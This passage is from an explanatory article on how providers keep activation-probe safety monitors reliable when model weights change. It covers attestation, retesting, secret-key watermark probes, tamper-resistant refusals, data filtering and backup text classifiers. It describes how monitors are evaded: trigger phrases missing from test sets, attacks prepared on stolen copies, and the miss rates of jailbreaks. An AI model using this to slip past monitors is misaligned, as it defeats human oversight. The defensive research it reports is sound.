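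The parties also have to trust whoever built the loading program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that each party build it independently from the same source code and check that the results are identical.

Attestation can restrain a commercial customer or a cloud company that has much to lose from being caught, but it is weaker against a state with a hardware laboratory. It could also help an outside auditor. According to Jin and colleagues, earlier work on "attestable audits" lets users confirm that the model answering them is one that passed a given audit. This would prevent a developer from sending the auditor one set of weights and serving users another, though the developer could still alter the model before the audit.

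### Retesting the monitor after each change

Hashes and attestation help little when the owner changes the weights on purpose. The provider can instead test directly whether the monitor still works. It runs a set of examples already labeled harmful or harmless through the old and new models, and compares the monitor's true and false positive rates at the threshold it uses. If the monitor has deteriorated, the provider can choose a new threshold, refit the probe or realign the activations, and then test again on examples it did not use for the repair.

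The size of the test set limits what a pass can show. If a monitor misses a share *m* of harmful requests, the chance that it catches all *n* independent test cases is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ

A monitor that misses 1% of harmful requests of a given kind has about a 5% chance of catching all 300 in a test. A perfect score on 300 cases is therefore reasonable evidence that the monitor misses no more than about 1% of such requests. With only 30 cases, a monitor that misses 10% would still get a perfect score about 4% of the time.

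Test results apply only to the kinds of requests in the test set. Suppose an altered model computes exactly the same activations as the original except when a request contains one particular phrase. If the phrase is not in the test set, every test score will be the same before and after the change, and the monitor will pass. Adding more ordinary examples won't help, and a tester can't try every possible phrase, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens. The same gap can arise by accident if, for example, a customer's fine-tuning changes how the model handles Portuguese legal text and the test set is in English.

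Egler's audits of fine-tuned models had this problem when they used a standard set of harmful requests. They did better when the agent could read the training data and write its own questions. A provider should likewise add cases from each customer's subject and language, and keep some secret so that nobody can prepare a model for them. Training the probe on several fine-tuned models together may make it less likely to fail, but the provider would still need to test it.

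Providers can also send known cases through the live service from time to time. This tests the complete system, including whether the software still calls the probe, even when no one has announced a change. NVIDIA notes that attestation typically happens once, at startup, so a recurring test is a useful addition.

### Monitors with a secret key

An ordinary probe uses a direction that already exists in the model, and anyone with the weights can fit a similar one. A thief could do this on a stolen copy to prepare requests that evade the probe on the developer's own service. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) proposes preventing this by choosing the direction at random and training the model to use it.

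The provider first draws a random vector *w* for each monitored layer from a secret key. It then fine-tunes the model on labelled answers. On harmful answers, the training pushes activations towards *w*, and on harmless ones it pushes them towards −*w*. A second term in the training loss penalises departures from the original model's word probabilities, so that the answers themselves change little. For each token *t*, the monitor calculates the cosine similarity

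*c*ₜ = (*h*ₜ·*w*) / (‖*h*ₜ‖ ‖*w*‖)

where *h*ₜ is the activation. It adds these values across the monitored layers, averages them over the answer with more weight on later tokens, and flags the answer if the result passes a threshold.

The direction *w* is hard to guess because the activation space has many dimensions. In *d* dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√*d*. For Qwen2.5 7B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, that is about 0.017, so an attacker's guess at *w* will almost certainly be nearly perpendicular to it.

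Aremu and colleagues compared the method on that model with an ordinary probe trained on the same data and layers, and with two published text classifiers. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed when its threshold was set for 1% false positives. In the last column, the attackers tuned their requests against a substitute monitor, which for the watermark had a different key.

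| Monitor | Three families of standard jailbreaks | Automated search that ignored the monitor | Automated search against a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 64–85% | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 39–77% | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 33–86% | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 34–67% | 68% | 37% |

The ordinary probe got worse when attackers could practise on a probe of their own, which supports the worry about stolen copies, but the watermark did not get worse with practice. With other pairs of keys, the share missed ranged from 24% to 59%, and practising against four keys at once did not appear to help against a fifth.

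The headline figure of 37% makes the watermark look better than it is. An attacker can ignore the monitor, and the search that did so evaded the watermark 68% of the time. That was the watermark's worst miss rate, compared with 88–93% for the other monitors. This is still a real improvement, but a monitor that misses about two thirds of one kind of attack needs other safeguards behind it. Random keys explain why practising on a substitute didn't help the attacker, but they don't clearly explain why practising worked less well than ignoring the monitor.

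The watermark also lowered the model's scores slightly, by 2.2 percentage points on a programming test and 1.7 on school mathematics. It made almost no difference on two of the other five tests.

The study assumes an attacker who may have the original model but cannot read the key, obtain the watermarked weights or query the detector. That assumption fits a company that hosts a watermarked version of an open-weight model, since its users can download the original but not the watermarked version. The results don't extend to an attacker who steals the watermarked weights or finds the key. They also don't show what happens when a customer fine-tunes the watermarked model. The watermark was added by fine-tuning, so more fine-tuning might well weaken it.

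After a leak, the provider could replace the key by training a new watermark into the model on its own servers, whereas a new ordinary probe would probably find much the same direction as the old one.

### Models that are harder to repurpose

None of these measures restrains someone who has the decrypted weights on private hardware. The remaining option is to make the model less useful for misuse before it leaves the developer.

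One approach is to make the model's refusals resist further training. The best-known early method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance, first published in 2024), simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks are less effective. Later tests have been discouraging. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences. It scored compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1 and counted only altered models that kept at least 90% of their score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model, including those with added defences, had a worst-case score above 0.74.

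TAR lowered the worst case for Llama 3 8B from 0.88 to 0.76, but the protected model scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. When the team applied seven defences itself, four left the average harmfulness of two assistant models within 0.04 of the undefended result. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches broadly the same conclusion.

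Developers' own tests seem to overstate how long these defences last. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers tested the defences, the best withstood several hundred steps, which a thief or downloader can easily run.

The defences may be more useful when a provider controls the training. Hossain's team also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After the team tuned the settings of a defence called Booster, it cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. The same settings did little against the strong attack. A provider that screens customers' data and limits the length of training could face attacks more like the weaker one.

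Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed texts related to biological threats from the initial training data. The models then did no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions that stood in for dangerous knowledge, and their general abilities changed only slightly. The study describes filtering as a uniquely strong defence against hostile fine-tuning. This makes sense, because restoring missing knowledge should take much more training than unlocking an ability the model already has, as in the sandbagging experiments.

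TamperBench did not test filtered models, so its poor results for refusal training don't apply to them. But filtering works best for knowledge that is rare and easy to separate from the rest. A developer probably could not remove a model's ability to write malicious code without also removing its ability to write software. A filtered model can presumably still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt.

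Both approaches limit what the model will do or can do, but neither protects the probe. After fine-tuning, a model that lacks knowledge of pathogens can still encode harmful requests in a different direction, and the old *w* and *b* will then fail as they would on any other model. These safeguards have the advantage of being part of the weights, so they go wherever the weights go, including to people who would never run a monitor.

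### Checks outside the model

A separate classifier that reads only text is unaffected when a provider fine-tunes, quantises or replaces the model, unless the text itself changes. For example, when researchers taught models to disguise their writing, OpenAI's moderation tool missed nearly all of it.

A safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's weights can still be inaccurate. The two text classifiers in Aremu's comparison missed between 39% and 90% of harmful answers. On the automated search that ignored the monitor, Llama Guard's AUC was 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Both classifiers are fairly small models that anyone can download and practise against. A current frontier model reading the same text would probably do better, but at a much higher cost.

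A text classifier is worth keeping mainly because changed weights are unlikely to disable both it and the probe at once. If each misses 30% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 9%. If an update then blinds the probe completely, the combined miss rate rises to 30%, compared with 100% for the probe alone. Real monitors share some of their mistakes, so the benefit is smaller, and using both also adds false alarms.

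Running a text classifier alongside the probe can also help reveal that the probe has failed. If the probe used to flag 80% of the requests that the text classifier flagged, and flags only 35% after an update, something has probably changed in the model or in the traffic. The provider can then investigate without waiting for its next scheduled test. This comparison requires the text classifier to read at least a random sample of all traffic. In a cascade, where the classifier reads only what the probe passes on, it would not see the requests that a blinded probe missed.

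Account controls, such as identity checks, usage limits and suspension, don't require reading the content. They restrain customers of a hosted service but not people who run the weights privately. The developer keeps some control over encrypted models on customers' machines. Under NVIDIA's design, the customer decides who may use the model and which records to keep, so the developer cannot suspend an individual user but can refuse to release the decryption key the next time the model starts. A copy already running may keep running until it restarts, because the key service normally checks it only at startup.
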